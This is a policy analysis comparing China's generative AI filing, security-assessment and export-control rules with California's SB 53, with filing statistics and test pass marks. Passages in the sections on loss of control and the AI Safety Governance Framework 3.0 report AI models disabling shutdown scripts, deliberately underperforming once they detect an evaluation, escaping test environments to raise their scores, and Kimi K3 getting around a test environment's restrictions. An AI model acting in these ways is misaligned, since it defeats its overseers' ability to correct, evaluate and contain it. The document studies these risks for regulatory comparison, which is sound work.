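A developer may also feel bound to ask permission before a release even where no rule requires it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 without fuss and seemingly without close scrutiny. One of the writers adds that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. The notes to a ChinaTalk podcast with Sheehan and the analyst Kevin Xu describe releasing a frontier model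 without a heads-up as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". Kimi K3 was released as downloadable weights, which raises separate questions about what the rules cover.

For a company that opens its own model to the public, the generative AI filing works as a licence. Zhang's description is more accurate for an application built on a filed model, where a local office records the product without requiring an assessment report. The two sides may disagree partly because they are looking at different companies.

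Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, accepts that the Chinese "release gate" is intrusive but argues that companies can plan for it because the government publishes its requirements. The argument is sound for the documents, since a developer can draft its keyword list and annotation rules while it is still training the model. It is weaker for the tests. Bit Wise found no official information on what the testers ask, and a company's experience might differ from that of another company tested three months earlier.

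### How many services have got through?

The CAC's list of accepted services has grown quickly. The agency accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. Bit Wise counted 190 filed models in August 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, put the total at 302 at the end of that year and reported 105 local registrations during the year. By 31 March 2025, the list had 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

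By the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 748 services and local offices had registered 435 applications (MLex, 2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that 988 generative AI services had completed filing by 30 June 2026 (*国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and that another 124 did so in July and August (*国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The latest figures, for 31 October 2026, are in the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

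| Date | Generative AI filings | Local registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | Bit Wise |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | MLex |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | Xinhua |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registration, the lighter route, grew faster, rising from about 31% of new entries in 2024 to 51% in the first ten months of 2026.

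Nobody outside the government knows the pass rate or how many companies applied, because the CAC does not publish refused or stalled applications. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% did not necessarily fail. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, according to Bit Wise, and may never have meant to put them online.

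The faster pace in 2024 is consistent with an easier procedure but does not show that the procedure became easier. Singer and Sheehan connect the rise with the CAC's growing confidence that it can control what language models tell users, but the number would also rise if more companies applied and the CAC accepted the same share as before. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the volume and was considering requiring the full procedure only for higher-risk models. In August of that year, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' compliance costs.

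The older algorithm registry had roughly 3,900 entries for generative AI services in November 2025, but there were fewer than 1,200 generative AI filings and local registrations combined at the end of that year. Some companies enter several algorithms for one product, some products are probably not public enough to need a filing or registration, and others may have been waiting in the queue. Without knowing the size of each group, we cannot tell whether this second step is a normal next stage or a serious obstacle.

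### Does a new model version need a new filing?

SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified model, but the Chinese duty applies to the service, and a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or web address. A company that updates its model every few weeks would face a much heavier burden if it had to go back to the CAC for another round of tests each time.

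According to Pi and colleagues, a provider must report any change to its filed information within ten working days. The filing covers the model's architecture and data sources, so a major new version would almost certainly have to be reported. But reporting a change is much less demanding than waiting for approval, and the ten-day rule does not settle whether the provider must repeat the tests.

The CAC's notices suggest that few updates lead to a changed filing. At the start of September 2026, 1,112 services were on its list. In September and October it listed 133 new filings and one changed filing. If one in ten of the existing services had received a substantially new model in those two months, and each had led to a published change, the CAC would have listed more than a hundred changed filings.

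The number may be this low for several reasons. Officials may not treat an ordinary upgrade as a change to the filing, or they may handle upgrades by telephone and leave them out of the notice. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, which would put it among the 133. Others may not report their upgrades. DeepSeek had released several generations of its model by November 2025 but had only two entries in the algorithm registry. This also suggests that a new version does not automatically produce a new entry, at least in that older registry, where the procedure is easier.

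Published legal guidance does not settle the question. A survey of the Chinese rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, summarises the Interim Measures as requiring a security assessment and a "filing or registration", and does not mention new model versions. It does list two neighbouring duties that may catch some of them:

- Under the deep synthesis provisions, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a new product, application or function with public opinion properties. A chatbot that starts to generate video has arguably gained such a function. One that only gives better answers probably has not.
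- Under rules in force since July 2026, the provider of a service that simulates a human personality for continuing emotional interaction, such as an AI companion, must assess it again when new technology changes the service in a major way. It must then submit the report to the provincial CAC. Ordinary customer service bots and work assistants are exempt.

The rule for AI companions explicitly requires a new assessment after a technical change. This suggests that the CAC did not already expect one after every major upgrade of every chatbot, although regulators do sometimes restate existing requirements.

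AppInChina's advice leans the other way, saying that a full filing is more likely when a provider operates a "new or modified model". But that advice addresses a company choosing between registration and filing for the first time, not a developer upgrading a chatbot that already has a number.

Outside observers seem to assume that control over updates is currently loose. Hogue-Spears lists tighter checks after retraining among the measures Beijing could add. In one of ChinaTalk's invented scenarios for a dangerous Chinese model, the CAC starts requiring a report on every major update, which suggests that companies don't have to file one now. The translators of the 2025 national standard, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies release new versions so quickly.

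A routine upgrade of a filed chatbot most likely does not require repeating the full procedure, but a separate product or an important new function may well require it. A careful developer would ask its provincial office before relying on this reading. If it is right, a company that puts six successive models behind one public chatbot in China may face one demanding review and some notices of change. An American company doing the same with frontier models would owe up to six transparency reports under SB 53, none of which would need approval.

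## What does the Chinese security assessment test, and does it cover the dangers SB 53 addresses?

The security assessment mainly tests the output a service gives its users. It checks for political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and harm to individuals, and it has numerical pass marks. It does not require testing whether the model could help build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own or escape its developer's control, which are the dangers SB 53 addresses. Chinese officials have written about those dangers in growing detail, but mostly in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

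### From TC260-003 to the national standard

The Interim Measures are too general to test a model against, so the detailed requirements come from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. In February 2024 the committee published TC260-003, a technical document on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included companies that take the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

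Companies have no direct legal duty to follow the standard, because the "T" in GB/T marks it as recommended. In practice they have little choice, because the standard supports the filing procedure and officials can withhold a filing number. Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, predicted that the standard might become binding in practice. According to the explainer, NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the written standard requires.

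Most of the test figures are the same in TC260-003 and the national standard, but the national standard moves nearly all of them from the main text to an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text keeps a 90% pass rate for answers and a 5% limit on harmful material in any source of training data. A company that misses one of the other figures can now argue that it still meets the standard, if its provincial office will consider the argument.

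The final text, in CSET's translation, also adds a requirement that developers regularly inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and new rules for models that run on a phone or another device. It loosens one rule, on users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspending a user who did so three times in a row or five times in a day, while the new standard lets the company choose the number.

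Three items in TC260-003, which CSET also translated, are missing from the national standard:

- a check on whether the supply of chips, software and computing power was secure;
- a rule that a service built on another company's foundation model must use one that the authorities have on file;
- a sentence on long-term risks, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

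Bit Wise found that some readers took the rule on foundation models as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval after fine-tuning such a model enough.

The sentence on long-term risks matters most for the comparison with SB 53 because it was the only place where the assessment documents mentioned dangers like those the California law addresses. It had no test attached, so removing it did not reduce what companies had to do. The committee may have decided that the subject belonged elsewhere, since its first AI Safety Governance Framework covered loss of control in September 2024, four months after the draft standard dropped the sentence.

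### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
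| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

The assessment requires more test questions per risk for the political and discrimination groups, which contain 17 risks in all, than for the other three groups. The keyword list and the set of questions a model must refuse have to cover only those two groups. A developer could therefore satisfy the keyword rule without any entries on trade secrets or medical errors.

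This emphasis comes partly from the regulator's history. Singer and Sheehan describe how the CAC, originally a manager of internet content, became the main technology regulator between 2020 and 2022. At the time, Party leaders worried that recommendation algorithms would replace officially approved news with personalised feeds, and that deepfakes would spread convincing falsehoods. The CAC built its first AI rules around those concerns and later adapted them to chatbots.

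### The tests and their pass marks

The developer runs the tests itself or hires an outside body to run them. According to Bit Wise, industry insiders said in 2024 that almost nobody had hired one. The officials' own tests may differ from the ones below.

| What the developer tests | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
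| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions for each check, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
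| Questions the model must not refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it uses to filter training data and screen what users type. The list must have at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the developer decides what the remaining 7,500 cover. It must update the list every week and the question banks every month.

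The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any filter removes or replaces answers, which may explain why it is lower than the marks for training data. A company cannot pass by adding a strict filter to a model that produces too many unacceptable answers, although it will probably want a filter once the service opens.

The limit on refusals also prevents a model from passing by declining every awkward question. Such a model would do very well on the forbidden questions, and its refusals would rarely contain a listed risk. The bank of questions it must answer therefore includes China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so the model has to discuss politics in an acceptable way.

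Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot. Reviewers find that 940 of its 1,000 answers (94%) are free of the listed risks, which passes. It refuses 291 of 300 forbidden questions (97%), which also passes. But it refuses 24 of 300 harmless questions (8%), which is above the 5% limit. The standard requires the model's output to pass all three tests, so it does not comply.

The developer then retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions, which passes that test, but it refuses only 282 of the forbidden ones, three short of the 285 it needs. Cases like this help explain why some companies go through several rounds of fine-tuning before a filing succeeds, especially where officials want more than the minimum. NetEase recommends aiming for a 97% refusal rate and preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000.

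The standard also requires a provider to have a procedure for repeating its own assessment after an important upgrade, and the reference method checks for a record of each repeat. Such an upgrade therefore leads to some testing even if the CAC does not reopen the filing. But Bit Wise found little guidance on which upgrades count as important.

It is harder to judge how reliable the results are. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data were difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could conceal noncompliant data. Officials can check the service's answers more easily, because they have accounts and can ask their own questions.

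### Where the list meets SB 53

The Chinese list overlaps only slightly with the dangers SB 53 addresses. SB 53 covers only mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. The Chinese list has no such threshold, so one defamatory answer counts as a failure.

| Harm | Chinese standard | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not named, though several broad categories could include it | Yes |
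| Cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight | Not named | Yes |
| A model escaping its developer's or user's control | No | Yes |
| Subversion, separatism or harm to the national image | Yes | No |
| Discrimination, defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement | Yes | No |
| An answer that endangers one user's health | Yes | No |

The Chinese assessment and SB 53 come closest to overlapping on weapons. Under the Chinese standard, instructions for making a nerve agent could count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security, endangering someone's health or content that other laws prohibit. A careful Chinese developer might well include questions about such weapons in its test bank, but the standard does not require them, and a developer could fill the terrorism category with questions about propaganda.

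For this kind of content, the Chinese standard is broader than SB 53 in one way. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The Chinese standard has no such exception, so prohibited content counts against a model even if the same material is available in a library.

The Chinese standard requires developers to watch for cyberattacks on their service, such as malicious prompts and data theft, whereas SB 53 covers cyberattacks that the model itself carries out. An auditor could therefore find that a Chinese service is well defended without learning whether its model can break into a hospital's network.

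Some harms probably fall outside both the Chinese assessment and SB 53. If an AI agent deleted a small company's records while trying to finish a task, the loss would be far below SB 53's threshold. The Chinese tests would probably not have caught the problem either, because they cover generated content and not actions.

### How a model can pass without a test for dangerous capabilities

A test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do, including when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Testers might give the model tools and a practice computer network and see how far it gets into the network, or measure how much it helps a novice plan laboratory work. The Chinese tests measure how the model responds to a set of questions, so a model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses to explain it passes that question.

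Bit Wise notes that the draft standard did not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into prohibited behaviour. The final version comes slightly closer by suggesting training with questions that could provoke risky output, but only as one possible measure. The required tests still consist of questions and answers, so they don't show what a determined user could extract with sustained effort.

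The pass mark also applies to the sampled questions as a whole. If a developer's bank of 2,000 questions included 20 about weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could give dangerous instructions in reply to all ten and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable. A 90% pass rate makes some sense for rude or biased answers, whose harm adds up gradually, but a single accurate answer may be enough to help someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

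This kind of test is not suited to detecting loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The Chinese standard includes no test for that behaviour. Officials may check for it in their own unpublished tests, but the public documents give no indication that they do.

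In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the Chinese rules as a whole mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, and they recommend that regulators start requiring evaluations of catastrophic risk. They also see the standard's numerical marks as evidence that China is willing to set safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. That seems generous, because the marks measure behaviour rather than capabilities, but they do show that the CAC is comfortable making developers meet numerical thresholds.

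SB 53 sets no pass mark for a model's tests and lets each large developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its advantage over the Chinese assessment is that developers must address these capabilities publicly, so outsiders could see if an assessment of biological risk was weak. A Chinese developer may never have to assess that risk.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

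Chinese guidance has moved much closer to SB 53's subject matter than the tests have. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Zhang and colleagues write that both versions also covered the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and they describe SB 53's listed dangers as directly parallel to the framework's.

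TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these risks as having already occurred. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse once they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns of AI agents that begin a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal, and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk.

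The framework has less legal force than its language suggests. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government", but the official announcement in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260 as the issuer, under the CAC's guidance. TC260 is a standards committee, so its framework can recommend measures but cannot create legal duties for companies.

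The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That could matter a good deal because companies in China need officials' goodwill. A developer that ignored the framework would break no rule but might face difficult questions at its next filing.

The framework may also indicate where the rules are heading. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version showed how the party-state studies a new technology before choosing a policy. For now, officials admit that the testing is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre named regular professional testing of safety guardrails among the gaps that urgently need filling. The same report quotes an official research institute's plan to combine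 companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

In May 2026, the CAC issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines therefore address loss of control, one of SB 53's dangers, more directly than the filing standard does. But a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a test of how much improvement is enough.

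### Voluntary commitments

Some Chinese companies have promised to do more than the assessment requires. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

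DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities but has not published the results. If SB 53 applied to DeepSeek as a large frontier developer and the tests formed part of its framework, it would have to publish a summary of the results when it released the model. The Chinese commitments are voluntary, so outsiders cannot demand a summary.

Chinese institutes are able to test models for some of the dangers SB 53 addresses, although the published filing standard does not call for such tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. That November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated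 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code.

### What binds and what is still a plan

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of SB 53's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Require a security assessment but name none of these dangers |
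| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but the practical benchmark for filing | Names none of them |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines | Cover loss of control while an agent is operating |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Covers loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks |
| Company commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Promise general safety tests and, since 2025, attention to frontier misuse |
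| Life-cycle standards and new AI legislation (November 2026) | Announced | No text yet |

An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also put AI risk monitoring and assessment into a binding statute. Zhang and colleagues mention no specific test for catastrophic risk in it, so its effect on developers will depend on later rules.

The latest announcement may eventually lead to such rules. In early November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would prepare safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, gives no text or starting date for the measures. It lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies the measures would probably affect.

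Standards that begin at development could apply to a model before it becomes a public service, unlike the present filing. If they included tests for dangerous capabilities, a Chinese developer might have to pass them, while an American developer only has to assess and report on such capabilities. The standards could also simply extend the existing content rules. A foreign ministry official had already told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, so the November announcement confirms that direction but does not settle what the standards will require.

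## Which releases does each set of rules leave out?

Whether China or California places the heavier burden on a developer depends on what the developer releases and to whom. China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt most other uses of generative AI. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models regardless of who the customers are or whether there are any. A Chinese start-up can therefore need official acceptance for a chatbot that SB 53 would not cover, while a large American company must send California reports on a model it has never released.

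| Kind of release | China | California (SB 53) | Heavier load before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model used only inside the company | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Framework and regular risk summaries, for large frontier developers | California |
| Small firm's public chatbot | Filing or local registration | Nothing, unless the firm has trained a frontier model | China |
| Weights posted for download | No clear filing duty, but export registration for some models since 16 October 2026 | Transparency report if it is a frontier model | California until October 2026, less clear since |
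| Service sold only to businesses | Often only the easier algorithm filing | Transparency report if it uses the developer's own frontier model | California for frontier models, China for others |
| Service offered only abroad | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Apparently the same report | California for frontier models |

### Models used only inside the company

Under Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English text), the rules apply to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop and use the technology without offering such a service. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs.

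A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and let its engineers use it for a year without filing anything under the Interim Measures. The exemption covers any model the public can't use, whatever its capabilities, including one that could break into a bank's network.

In SB 53, by contrast, catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the text in AGORA. A developer can therefore have legal duties for a model it hasn't released. A large frontier developer must cover internal use in its framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from that use.

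Under the revenue threshold, a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and less than $500 million in yearly revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs neither a framework nor the summaries. If it keeps its model in-house, it has to file no more advance paperwork with California than a Chinese company does with the CAC, although it would still have to report a critical safety incident.

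### A small firm's chatbot

The thresholds in the state laws completely exempt most small companies. For example, a ten-person company in Fresno that builds a homework chatbot on a large developer's model would have no obligations under SB 53. If it has never trained a frontier model, it is not a frontier developer. The New York and Illinois laws will not change that in January, because they use the same thresholds.

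A similar company in Chengdu needs at least a local registration with the CAC before it launches its chatbot, and probably the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy. Article 2 makes no exception for small companies or small models.

California's SB 53 is also unclear about fine-tuning. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The more natural reading is that this counts only the company's own computing, which would exempt a small company that downloads a very large model and trains it a little further. But the law adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, so it could also be read as counting the whole total toward the small company.

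California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

China's rules affect far more companies than the state laws do, but this has little bearing on the race argument, which concerns the few developers whose models are near the frontier. For example, a Chinese tutoring start-up can wait months for a filing number without slowing DeepSeek down.

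### Weights posted for download

As worded, the Chinese rules probably do not require a filing for an open-weight release, in which a developer posts a model's trained parameters for download. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide a content-generating service and does not mention downloads, and the parameters generate nothing until someone runs them. Opening a public chatbot that runs on those parameters does require a filing.

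Chinese companies' recent releases fit this reading. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese regulation of services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, and notes that companies have kept releasing open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government could have stopped these releases by legal or other means, so Webster infers that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk.

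Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, in July 2026, three months before the export registration began, so the release needed no such registration. This does not prove that Moonshot released the weights before filing a service that uses the model. That order is difficult to establish for any company with a public chatbot, because the chatbot may already have a filing number and a new model behind it probably does not need another. There may therefore be no separate filing to compare with the release date.

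Webster suggests several reasons why officials have tolerated these releases. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Anyone using one to organise dissent would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. Developers also already train some political restraint into the weights. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

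Under SB 53, posting a frontier model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report by the time the download opens. The act treats downloads and paid API access the same way, even though only API access can be withdrawn later. A developer can post a model below the computing threshold without a report.

Until October 2026, an American developer releasing a frontier model's weights had to meet more legal requirements than a Chinese developer doing the same. The difference may have been smaller in practice if Chinese developers sought informal approval before release.

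### Services sold only to businesses or only abroad

Companies that use generative AI to develop products for business customers may be exempt from the Interim Measures, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI*, 2023). Bit Wise also found that these products face significantly lower regulatory hurdles than public ones, and thought some companies might focus on business customers as a result.

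A supplier cannot rely fully on this exemption, because officials interpret "public-facing" broadly, and many suppliers to business clients complete at least the easier filing. Customers may also push a supplier to complete the harder filing, because a client that puts the supplier's model into a public app can use local registration only if the model already has a filing number. Otherwise, the client would have to do the harder filing itself.

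Article 2 exempts services offered only outside mainland China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they wait for the result of their filing at home. A company can therefore compete with American companies for customers in Brazil or Indonesia before the CAC has decided on its filing. This weakens the simplest reply to the race argument, that Chinese developers cannot be gaining ground because they must wait for the CAC.

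SB 53 has no similar exemption. Selling even one corporate client access to a frontier model is a deployment, because the client is a third party under the act. The definition of deployment also has no territorial limit, so a company in San Francisco that launched a new frontier model only in Japan would apparently still have to publish a transparency report.

### The export proposals of October 2026

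On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued a joint notice proposing to add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26.

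The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine:

- the developer used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The Chinese draft uses the same computing threshold as California, but its other two tests can cover models that SB 53 does not. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, training it on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly an eighth of California's threshold, but the model's size alone would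 bring it under the Chinese draft.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 ranks it in the global top ten, so it would meet the ranking test.

Developers will find the ranking test hard to plan for. The rankings concern performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not specify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A model's position also depends on what its rivals release that month. By contrast, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the act's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

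Some of the proposed controls depend on training data or use, regardless of model size. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Xinhua reports that it would also prohibit exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. These cyber controls would cover risks closer to those in SB 53, but they would limit who abroad may receive the technology and would not require a safety test.

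The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through a website, an app or an API does not receive the technology, so the controls would not apply. They would apply if a company installed the model on a customer's servers abroad, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on cases where a Chinese company trains or runs its model on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to EconoTimes.

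The draft export controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and future open releases can receive automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also notes. The commerce ministry described this treatment as permission granted more or less upon reporting.

### The registration now in force

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but one duty began on the day of the notice. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on the commerce ministry's online platform before it exports any of the listed technologies. The ministries' notice applies this to:

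- transfers of ownership to someone abroad;
- licences for use abroad;
- changes that give a foreign party ownership or control of the technology's owner;
- any other case the ministry specifies.

Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October also need registration.

The Manus case probably helped prompt the rule on foreign control. Manus developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and 荣 presents the case as an important impetus for the new controls.

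DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly named as having registered. On 22 October, six days after the notice, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that both had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing (玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*). The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to openly release several models and license them overseas (第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). The evidence for MiniMax is stronger because the company announced its registration itself.

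MiniMax registered models it had not yet released as well as recent ones, so the procedure was a pre-release obligation for at least the unreleased models. The announcement also shows that MiniMax understood the duty to include open releases, which the notice does not list separately. It probably read the duty this way because an open-weight licence lets people abroad use the developer's intellectual property.

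Some in the industry welcomed the procedure. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that smaller companies had previously had to judge the limits themselves and had often held back overseas to avoid risk. A clear procedure can therefore be less of a burden than unwritten rules, even though it adds a step.

### How much of the open-weight gap does this close?

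The registration closes only part of the gap. A Chinese developer with a sufficiently large or highly ranked model must now inform the state before posting the weights, but officials do not have to test the model first. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal, none of which would show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It suits an ordinary licensing contract better than a public download, which has no single recipient and usually no price.

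The controls also apply only to what leaves China, so they add no safety review when people in the country download a model and run it privately. A smaller model may not meet any of the three tests. Once a company releases a model openly, the public-domain exemption applies, so officials have little left to control.

Even so, if the catalogue takes effect as drafted, the government will have a more formal way to stop a release. Companies will need a licence to release a restricted model openly, and the ministries could grant licences less automatically if they became worried about a particular capability. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *No, China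 isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is not stopping open models now but is making clear that it can.

American developers can face similar intervention from the federal government. PBS News reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restrictions. The request was unrelated to SB 53, and preempting the state laws would not prevent another.

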